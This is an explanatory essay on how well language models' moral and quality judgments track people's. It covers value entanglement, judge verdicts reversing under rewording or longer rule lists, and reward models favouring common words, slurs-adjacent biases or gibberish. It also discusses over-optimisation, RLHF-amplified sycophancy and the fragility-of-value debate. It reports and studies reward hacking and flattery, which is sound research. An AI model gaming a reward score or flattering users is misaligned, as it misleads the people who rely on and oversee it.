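A model might order moral acts correctly and still confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested this in *Value Entanglement* (2026) with 68 sentences that varied separately in morality and grammar. The acts included donating a kidney to a stranger and selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and each appeared both in correct English and with increasing numbers of mistakes. People and models rated the sentences for morality and for grammar from −10 to 10.

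The models' moral ratings correlated strongly with people's average ratings (0.91 to 0.98) and hardly changed when the grammar was bad. But a sentence's moral content affected some models' grammar ratings. Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects and −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning children at a rest stop. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.05 in people, 0.58 in GPT-3.5 and 0.46 in Qwen.

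Moral context also affected Qwen's ratings of objects' value. When Cho and colleagues had Qwen rate objects such as a watch on their own, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with real price. When the objects were mentioned in sentences about good or bad acts, the correlation with price fell to 0.24, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act. Removing the moral direction from Qwen's internal activity raised the correlation with price in the moral sentences from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer, so moral information was interfering with the judgment.

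OpenAI's text-embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, confused morality with grammar, but GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not in their answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's chatbots may have a similar confusion internally that their answers don't show. This is only a possibility, because the embedding model is separate from the chatbots.

The effect matters for typicality because Rosch also used the word "good" in her question, so her instructions had to separate typicality from liking. A model that confuses kinds of good might rate kind acts as better examples of almost anything, although Cho and colleagues did not test this.

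### Do the moral studies conflict?

Li, Teng and Wang describe models as morally indifferent, while Yu and colleagues describe moral structure that aligns with human judgment. The two studies disagree much less than their titles and abstracts suggest, because they measured different things.

A moral foundation covers both a virtue and the corresponding vice. Reblitz-Richardson labels the first foundation "care/harm" and counts a sentence about cruelty as an example of it. A model could therefore have a clear direction for care/harm that places kindness and cruelty at the same end. It would pass the tests of whether models distinguish foundations but fail a test of whether they distinguish opposed categories such as kindness and cruelty.

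Directions also measure something different from typicality. Suppose the kind texts in a dataset average 5 along a kindness direction, and two new texts are at 5 and 9. The text at 9 scores higher, as in the boundary account. But if typicality depends on closeness to the centre of the category, the text at 5 is more typical, other things being equal. Directions may therefore be a reasonable way to look for degree, but a study that uses only directions can't show whether a model has prototypes.

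Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label. This makes sense for checking whether a direction works at all, but it removes many of the borderline and unusual cases needed to test typicality. Using the layer where the foundation stands out most could also hide typicality, if moral categories behave like the everyday ones that Shani and colleagues tested.

The results of Cho and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that models fail to distinguish opposed moral categories. Qwen2.5-7B's position along a moral direction differed reliably between good and bad acts, and its stated ratings matched people's almost perfectly. But giving away a kidney and selling fake cancer drugs are very far apart morally, and such clear cases can inflate a correlation, as they can with ratings of harm. The norms in *Social Chemistry 101* concern everyday behaviour, where the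 differences are smaller, so a model could plausibly separate the extremes but distinguish everyday cases poorly.

The studies also report different effects of later training on moral structure, but both findings can be true, because a model can separate moral from non-moral text more reliably without ordering the moral texts by typicality. Li, Teng and colleagues found that training on answers left this structure largely unchanged. Yu and colleagues found changes that varied between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning made the care foundation stand out more, and the share of layers in which moral posts scored on the wrong side of the baseline fell from 33% to 4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five foundations became less distinct.

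*Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, helps explain how a model's answers can change while the structure behind them stays the same. It examines how the moral framing of an event influences a model's verdict on it. In a model without instruction tuning, the framing could be read from the model's representations but had no causal effect on the verdict. In the instruction-tuned version, the same representation did affect the verdict, and it was 8.4 times as closely aligned with the part of the model's activity that determines the judgment. Instruction tuning had changed how the model used information it already had. Training on moral annotations might work the same way, which would explain why it corrects a model's answers to familiar questions without reorganising its categories.

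### Do moral annotations measure typicality?

Rosch asked people directly how good an example of a category each item was. The annotators of *Social Chemistry 101* answered other questions, including how good or bad a behaviour is, how many people would agree, and which moral foundations it involves. In the terms used for Ana's texts, the first concerns degree, the second something close to spread, and the third category membership. Li and colleagues therefore constructed the typicality in their March study's moral vectors from such labels and prototype theory.

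Degree is a poor substitute for typicality in many moral categories. Telling a teacher that the dog ate your homework is a very typical lie but not a very bad one, while lying under oath to send an innocent person to prison is far worse and much less typical. If the vectors treat the worst cases as central, a model that places the homework lie at the centre of lying would be marked wrong, even though most people would probably agree with it. Degree may work better for categories such as bullies, where the extreme case is also the most typical.

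Agreement between people has a similar problem. Nearly everyone would agree that feeding a grieving friend's cat is kind, so we can't use high agreement to distinguish it from offering dinner, which is more typical.

This doesn't undermine the gains in robustness, since training the internal structure on human moral labels could make a model harder to mislead whether those labels measure typicality, degree or a mixture of the two. It does affect the explanation, because the claim that the gains come from prototypes requires a measure of how central each case is.

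Such a measure would be easy to get. Researchers could ask one group of people how kind each text is and another group how good an example of a kind message it is, then choose texts on which the two ratings differ. A model that matched people on both would treat "Sorry for your loss" as a more typical condolence than the text about the cat, but still score the text about the cat as kinder.

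## Do wording and context move a model's judgment where people's would hold?

An AI judge that finds an offer of dinner kinder than "Sorry for your loss" should still find it kinder after a typo in either text is corrected. Researchers test this by keeping the substance fixed, changing the presentation and counting how many verdicts reverse. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated the test for 12 kinds of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even a strong trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is highly susceptible to several biases.

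A count of reversals can mislead. Many models choose their words partly at random, so some verdicts reverse even when nothing in the prompt has changed. People's verdicts also depend on context. "He's in a better place now" is kinder if Ana shares the sender's faith, and a model that ignored this would be less like people. A low count can mislead too, since a model that gave the same verdict on everything would never reverse. A reversal shows that a model departs from people's judgment only if people given the same change would have kept their verdict, and they sometimes wouldn't. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person sometimes rates two paraphrases of a request very differently.

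### Recasting answers as lists

Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared AI judges' verdicts with people's to find features that could explain their disagreements. To test those features, they altered the answers in cases where the two had agreed and counted how often the AI judges reversed their verdicts. The table gives the average reversal rates reported in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*.

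| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

In the article's breakdown, 28.6% is the figure for lists alone and the average across all five features is 16%, although the article's summary gives 28.6% as the average. Rewriting answers as lists reversed 39.4% of verdicts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6%.

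People had judged the original answers, but the paper's abstract mentions no new human verdicts on the altered ones. Some answers are easier to follow as lists, so people might change their verdicts too. If they reversed 20% of them on the same lists, only about 9 of the 28.6 points would reflect a difference between the model and people. For a value like kindness, the format can also be part of what people are judging. If the offer to Ana were rewritten as "Dinner: Thursday. Conversation: optional," it would contain the same help, but most people would probably find it colder.

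To correct for bias, Koo and colleagues estimate how much each feature sways a judge and subtract that amount. This corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias, according to EconoTimes. If people also like lists a little, subtracting the whole effect would overcorrect.

Some reversals may be good judgment. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, emotional rewrites and fabricated citations changed verdicts the most. When a fabricated citation changed a verdict, the new verdict went against the answer containing it 89% of the time. A person who spotted an invented source would probably also turn against that answer.

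### Retelling a moral dilemma

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum about who is to blame in personal conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

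| Change to the post | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling | 27.3% |

When a model judged the same unaltered post three times, its verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average. Trivial edits therefore had little effect on most models beyond this variation. GPT-4.1 was an exception. Its repeated verdicts differed for only 3.9% of posts, but trivial edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

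The two retellings average 24.3%, which the paper attributes to a shift in point of view. But the original posts are already in the first person, so only the third-person version changes the narrator, and most of the effect probably comes from something else. Both retellings removed the forum's language, for example by replacing "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole") with "Am I at fault", and the researchers say they tailored the models' instructions to each format. People might also answer those two questions differently, because being at fault is not the same as being an asshole.

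Across all the rewrites, 58% of changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them. The rest were smaller changes, such as from blaming the narrator alone to blaming everyone.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict, but nobody asked people to judge the different versions. The model's verdicts changed most often on posts where its answers already varied between tries, or where it had blamed everyone or no one. People also waver on borderline cases, as they did over whether bookends are furniture, so they might have reversed many of the same verdicts.

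In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the rewrite replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. A human reader might react the same way, because the narrator now seems unwilling to reconsider.

Verdicts that shift when only the instructions change are harder to defend. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%, though a person would read the same words either way.

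Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices matter more than how the post is written. But they chose these 100 posts so that each of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts appeared equally often. In the full dataset, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained too many unstable cases for a fair comparison with the rewrites.

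### How framing reaches the verdict

In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that instruction tuning connects moral framing to a model's verdict, and they measured the size of this effect. They wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each of 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, then measured how strongly the model Gemma-3-4B favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the actions were justified. The measure is the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means "Yes" and "No" are equally likely.

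The instruction-tuned model averaged about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and 0.1 for the sympathetic ones. At those averages, it would almost never call the action justified in the condemning and abstract versions, and would do so about half the time in the sympathetic ones. Before instruction tuning, the same model's results for the sympathetic and condemning versions differed by only 0.04. All ten instruction-tuned models in the study shifted towards "Yes" on the sympathetic versions.

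To find where this happens, Konrad and colleagues copied the model's internal state from one version of a dilemma into its processing of another. At layer 20 of 34, copying the state from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference between the two verdicts, and copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. They also identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed most to the effect. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

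Tone alone doesn't explain the shift, which was still 10.78 on ten dilemmas where all versions used a similar emotional vocabulary. What the versions say may matter more. In the sympathetic version of one *Attack on Titan* dilemma, the narrator explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he saw no other way to save them. People would presumably weigh these reasons too.

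The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the model gives such reasons too much weight. The steadier model isn't necessarily closer to people, since the reasons hardly changed its verdicts. Some excuses also didn't help with the tuned model. In 17 dilemmas the sympathetic version made "Yes" less likely, and in 15 of those the wrongdoer was telling the story.

### One rule or fifty-seven

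A judge model's verdict on one rule can also depend on which other rules it is given. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour. In one conversation, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

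The researchers coded a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. If breaking any rule breaks the whole list, the verdict on the list should equal the highest verdict on any single rule:

*Y*(list) = max *Y*(rule)

A judge counted as inconsistent on a conversation when this equation failed. Across six judges, the inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

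Some of this rise would occur even if context had no effect. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of conversations on each rule, independently, would flag at least one of two rules 2% of the time and at least one of 57 rules 44% of the time. But context clearly had an effect too, since between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, had significantly different violation rates inside the full list. Almost all of those shifts were towards leniency. When judges had to give a verdict on every rule first, their overall verdict nearly always matched those individual verdicts. The inconsistency therefore came from reading individual rules differently, not from failing to combine the results.

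Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two.
- **Training.** They rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the list matched what its original verdicts on single rules implied. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts changed, compared with 36.4% of its verdicts on the list.
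- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated process produced two clearer lists, which stated priorities between rules and added exemptions. These made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent that had not been before, and made 4.0% inconsistent.

Consistency doesn't show which verdict people would share. The researchers say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the list would have been equally valid, and no people judged the conversations. Many of the largest shifts involved rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational." A judge that sees only "Be creative" may fault a plain answer to a plain question, while a judge that also sees the other rules has a reason to accept it. Lawyers also read each provision of a statute in light of the rest, as the researchers point out, although the law usually states openly which rule takes priority.

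Other cases are much harder to justify. Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that answered yes when a user asked whether their family would be better off if the user died. Olmo-3-32B, acting as the judge, marked this answer as breaking a rule against encouraging self-harm when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57 rules. People seem very unlikely to reverse their verdict on that answer just because the list of rules is longer.

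### Giving people the same changes

A few studies have tested people as well. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, tested people and models for the same biases, including being swayed by appeals to authority or attractive formatting, and found both vulnerable to varying degrees. In 2025, Vincent Cheung and colleagues gave people and models moral dilemmas with the question worded in opposite ways. Most of the models tended to answer "no" with either wording, so their advice reversed when the wording did. People did not show this bias.

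To test whether context affects a model's judgment more than people's, both need to see the same context as well as the same items. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judging answers about videos received a few worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples accepted the answer, the model's acceptance rate rose to 20–30 points above the human consensus. When the examples were balanced or mostly rejected the answer, it stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. Compared with that consensus, the model was clearly too lenient after seeing mostly accepting examples, but people shown the same examples might have become more lenient too.

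*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares people and an AI judge on the same pairs of stories. People preferred the stories by reasoning models 55.2% of the time, and the judge preferred them 98.3%. The judge also tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (correlation −0.70 between sentence length and score). This suggests that style influenced the judge, but confirming that sentence length itself made the difference would require having the judge score the same story rewritten with shorter sentences.

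A better test would show each version to a different random group of people, since anyone who saw both might notice the change and try to be consistent. Suppose 80% of people and 80% of a model's answers favor an offer of dinner over "Sorry for your loss." Rewriting the offer as a list lowers those shares to 70% for people and 40% for the model. The model's share has fallen by 40 points and people's by 10, a difference of 30 points.

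Collecting ratings as well as verdicts would show changes too small to reverse a verdict. If a rewrite lowers an answer's kindness rating by five points, the verdict reverses if the answer was ahead by three points but not if it was ahead by 50. A reversal rate therefore depends partly on how many close pairs the researchers chose. Researchers would also need to check the model's ratings against people's, because Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of "true" or "false."

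## Is the case a model scores highest one that people would call best?

A reward model can rank ordinary answers correctly and still be badly wrong about the answer it scores highest. Training on the scores makes high-scoring answers more common, so this mistake can lead to answers unlike any that people rated.

Suppose a condolence text gets kinder with each offer of help until the offers become overbearing, and people's average rating of a text with *x* offers is 40 + 20*x* − 2*x*². A simple model is trained only on texts with up to two offers and fits a straight line to their ratings.

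| Offers of help | People's rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 | 57 |
| 2 | 72 | 73 |
| 5 | 90 | 121 |
| 10 | 40 | 201 |

The line is never off by more than 1.4 points on the texts it learned from, and it orders every pair of them correctly. But it gives its highest score to whichever text has the most offers, and people find a text with ten offers no kinder than one with none. Real reward models can also learn curves, but they could not learn from these data where the curve turns down.

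### The average case and the ideal case

The best example of a category may be far from its average member. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026) gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, for which the ideal is zero calories. Few foods have no calories, so the average diet food is some way from the ideal, yet people judge foods to be better examples the closer they come to it.

Barsalou discovered this in the 1980s while studying categories that people make up to meet a goal. Researchers later found that ideals also matter in more ordinary categories. People judge vegetables partly by their resemblance to other vegetables and partly by how nutritious they are. Ideals are central to how people think about traits such as extroversion and conscientiousness. Kindness is a trait too, so its best examples are probably close to an ideal and may be rare.

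Most condolence messages to a bereaved person say that the sender is sorry and offer help if it's needed. An ideal one might say that the sender will take care of a particular chore, with no need to reply. A model that has learned what a typical condolence looks like would score the usual message highest. If a model has instead learned which features make a message kinder, but not when adding more of them stops helping, it would choose a message with ten offers of help.

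There may also be more than one ideal. Barsalou cites cross-cultural research in which different groups had different ideals even for trees.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Scoring every possible answer to a question is feasible if answers are limited to one token, usually a word or part of one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten publicly available reward models, nine of which were in the top twenty on RewardBench. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored all of the about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens in each model's vocabulary. The table shows results for two models from the same developer.

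| | Model built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Model built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | "rape", "Hitler", "murderers", racial slurs | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

The highest-scoring words are reasonable answers, although "sonder" is an odd one. A writer coined it in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. More worryingly, the Llama model scored "homosexuals" below almost everything else in its vocabulary, including most fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers used to train reward models, so the models learn to score the names themselves low.

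To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where visitors see two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. Over 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. Without ties, this means a model ordered about 65% of pairs as people did, and two models agreed on about 78%.

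The models also disagreed about which item was best. Five put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Human visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320, which is still in the top 5%. Part of the difference probably comes from the question. The models had to name the greatest thing, whereas visitors chose which of two items they ranked higher, and some may have been thinking of importance. The visitors were also self-selected and saw pictures.

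Longer answers gave stranger results. The researchers started from a meaningless string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score that the Gemma model gave it. For the same question about the greatest thing, the search found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4, while the best single token, "LOVE", had scored 4.6. If these scores followed the Bradley-Terry model, over 99% of people would prefer "** LIFE." to "LOVE". When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever and allowed longer answers, one search produced near-gibberish that ended "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5.

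Nobody asked people to judge these strings, but few would call them the best answers. The single-token search covered the whole vocabulary and found sensible words, but adding a few tokens was enough to find nonsense. So a model can score a sensible answer highest among a limited set of candidates and still score nonsense highest among a larger set. Training might never produce such strings, however, because it starts from a model that writes normal sentences and usually penalises drifting away from them.

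### Why typical text can score too high

Reward models can also score an answer too highly because it is a common word. Christian and colleagues found that all ten models gave higher scores to more common words when the question asked for the best thing ever. Much of this effect arose because positive words tend to be more common in English. After the researchers corrected for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for that question, but in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The models therefore seem to favour common words, at least for some questions.

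Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit this preference from the language models they are built on. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar preference, for typical text, to the people who provide the training data. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour typical text for this reason, even a reward model that copied them perfectly would favour it.

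*Verbalized Sampling* represents this preference as a small bonus. If a language model gives an answer probability *p* before preference training, the answer's score is

score = true quality + *a* ln *p*

Here *a* is the size of the bonus. To estimate it, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from an Nvidia dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness. On average, people rated the more probable answer as more helpful, and the estimate of *a* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities.

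This supports the theory but doesn't fully establish it. Two answers can be equally correct even if one is clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more probable. So some of the apparent bonus could reflect real quality that the correctness ratings don't measure.

### How a small bonus narrows the answers

Training can turn a slight preference for typical text into a strong one. With *b* as the strength of the penalty for drifting, the formula that Du and colleagues give for the ideal result of training is

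new probability ∝ *p* × *e*^(score/*b*)

Replacing the score with true quality plus the bonus gives

new probability ∝ *p* × *e*^(quality/*b*) × *e*^((*a*/*b*) ln *p*)

The last factor equals *p* to the power *a*/*b*, so

new probability ∝ *p*^(1 + *a*/*b*) × *e*^(quality/*b*)

When two answers are equally good, the quality factor doesn't affect the split between them. Suppose the original model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the power is 6, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶ = 11.4 and the split becomes about 92 to 8. With a stronger penalty of *b* = 0.5, the power is 2 and the split is about 69 to 31. Without any bonus, it stays at 60 to 40.

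The measured bonus can't be put directly into this formula, because the researchers calculated it from log probabilities per token, while *p* is the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a bonus of 0.57 per unit of average log probability gives a power of 1 + 0.57/(100 × 0.1) = 1.06. This would change a 60-to-40 split between two such answers only to about 61 to 39.

But one kind of text can still crowd out another. Suppose 60% of a model's condolences are clichés and 40% are more original, and the clichés' average log probability per token is 0.5 higher. With the same penalty, the bonus multiplies the odds of a cliché by *e*^(0.57 × 0.5/0.1), or about 17. Clichés then make up about 96% of the condolences, even if both kinds are equally good.

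Models often give very similar answers. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt required every option to be equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

Training data and reinforcement learning itself could also be causes, alongside raters' preference for typical text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes one study in which answers stayed diverse when a model learned from examples and became less diverse during preference training, as the theory predicts. It also describes a study that traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening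 and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning favours correct answers a model already gives often, even without a bonus. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, and training can't reward it if it never appears.

Narrowing also does not always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models' answers can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

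Models can often still produce the less typical answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, which increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity. Asking for probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers at once worked about as well.

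### What happens when training pushes harder

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as training pushes towards higher scores. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and scored the results with the large model.

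One way to optimise is to write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers. Gao and colleagues measured drift from the original model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence *K*, which is 0 when nothing has changed. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives

*K* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. If *d* is the square root of *K*, the improvement in the large model's score followed these formulas:

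best of *n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model and the method. In both cases, the large model's score rises and then falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising, an effect called over-optimisation. When the method is choosing the best of *n*, the large model's score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

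Random errors alone would not cause the fall. Suppose a model's score equals true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, 2 points better than the mean, and the other 2 points are noise. Half of any increase in score is real, so choosing higher-scoring answers always improves expected quality. The fall requires a different kind of error, such as the model continuing to add points for offers of help after people have had enough.

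In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing drift worked like stopping the training early and didn't improve the true score at any given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more data did help, but the models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Developers who train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, face the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

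Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the greatest possible improvement is roughly

σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(*pM*)))

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is now the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the drift *K* reaches ln(*pM*), drifting further can't raise this limit, and the model risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the possible improvement by about 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

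They tested the prediction on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest model trained on its labels, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best improvement. ln *M* alone explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth but can't determine its exact form.

These studies all used a model as the judge, so they don't show directly when people would stop seeing an improvement. People were the judges in the LitBench experiment, and they only slightly preferred the AI-written stories that the reward model scored highest to those it scored lowest. But that model had learned from a Reddit forum and may have been bad at judging AI-written stories.

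### Are values like faces?

In 2009 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by anything other than detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, an idea often called the fragility of value. For example, if an AI learned everything people care about except variety, it might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant experience.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how much this should worry us by comparing values with human faces. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet image models trained on photographs produce convincing faces, although nobody gave them a complete list of what a face needs. Models might learn values from examples just as well.

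Critics replied that these models produce images that resemble their training data, rather than searching for the most facelike image possible. A program that searched for the image a face detector scored highest could end up with something that looks nothing like a face. An AI that pursues values would be more like that program, because it would search for the actions or futures with the highest score.

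Defenders of the comparison answered that nobody has to use a detector that way. An image generator can combine knowledge of what images usually look like with a score for how well an image fits the request. An AI could similarly consider realistic plans and favour those that score well. The critics countered that this sacrifices quality for typicality, since the most probable essay is not the best one and a very good future might look nothing like the present.

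The evidence from reward models supports parts of both positions. Grace is right that a model can learn a lot about a fuzzy value without a definition. Most of the top words in the one-word experiment were things that people value, and moderate optimisation improved the true score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though every reward model was imperfect. Acting on a learned value that is slightly wrong therefore doesn't immediately ruin everything.

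But the critics are right that a model can sort ordinary cases well and still give its highest score to nonsense. The defenders' remedy of considering only realistic options helps, but it doesn't make the score safe to maximise. When Gao and colleagues chose the best of *n* answers, the original model had written every candidate, so all were answers it could plausibly give. The true score still fell when *n* was large enough.

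Faces may also be an unusually easy case, because an average face is a good face and a generator loses little by staying close to what is typical. If kindness is more like dieting, with an ideal that few examples reach, a generator that stays close to the typical case will miss some of the best ones. The coffee joke is a mild example of this.

How fragile a learned value is therefore depends on how hard the system searches and how much it has learned about the cases it might find. The experiments covered chatbot answers and searches of limited strength, so they don't show what would happen if a far more capable AI searched through plans for the whole world, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

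Another difference is that people recognise faces almost perfectly, so they can tell when a generator has failed. They are worse at judging advice and much worse at judging complicated plans. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that raters may favour an answer that feels supportive to the user even when they don't share the user's belief. A reward model that copied those raters perfectly would score flattery too highly, and a search for the highest-scoring answer would probably return a flattering one.
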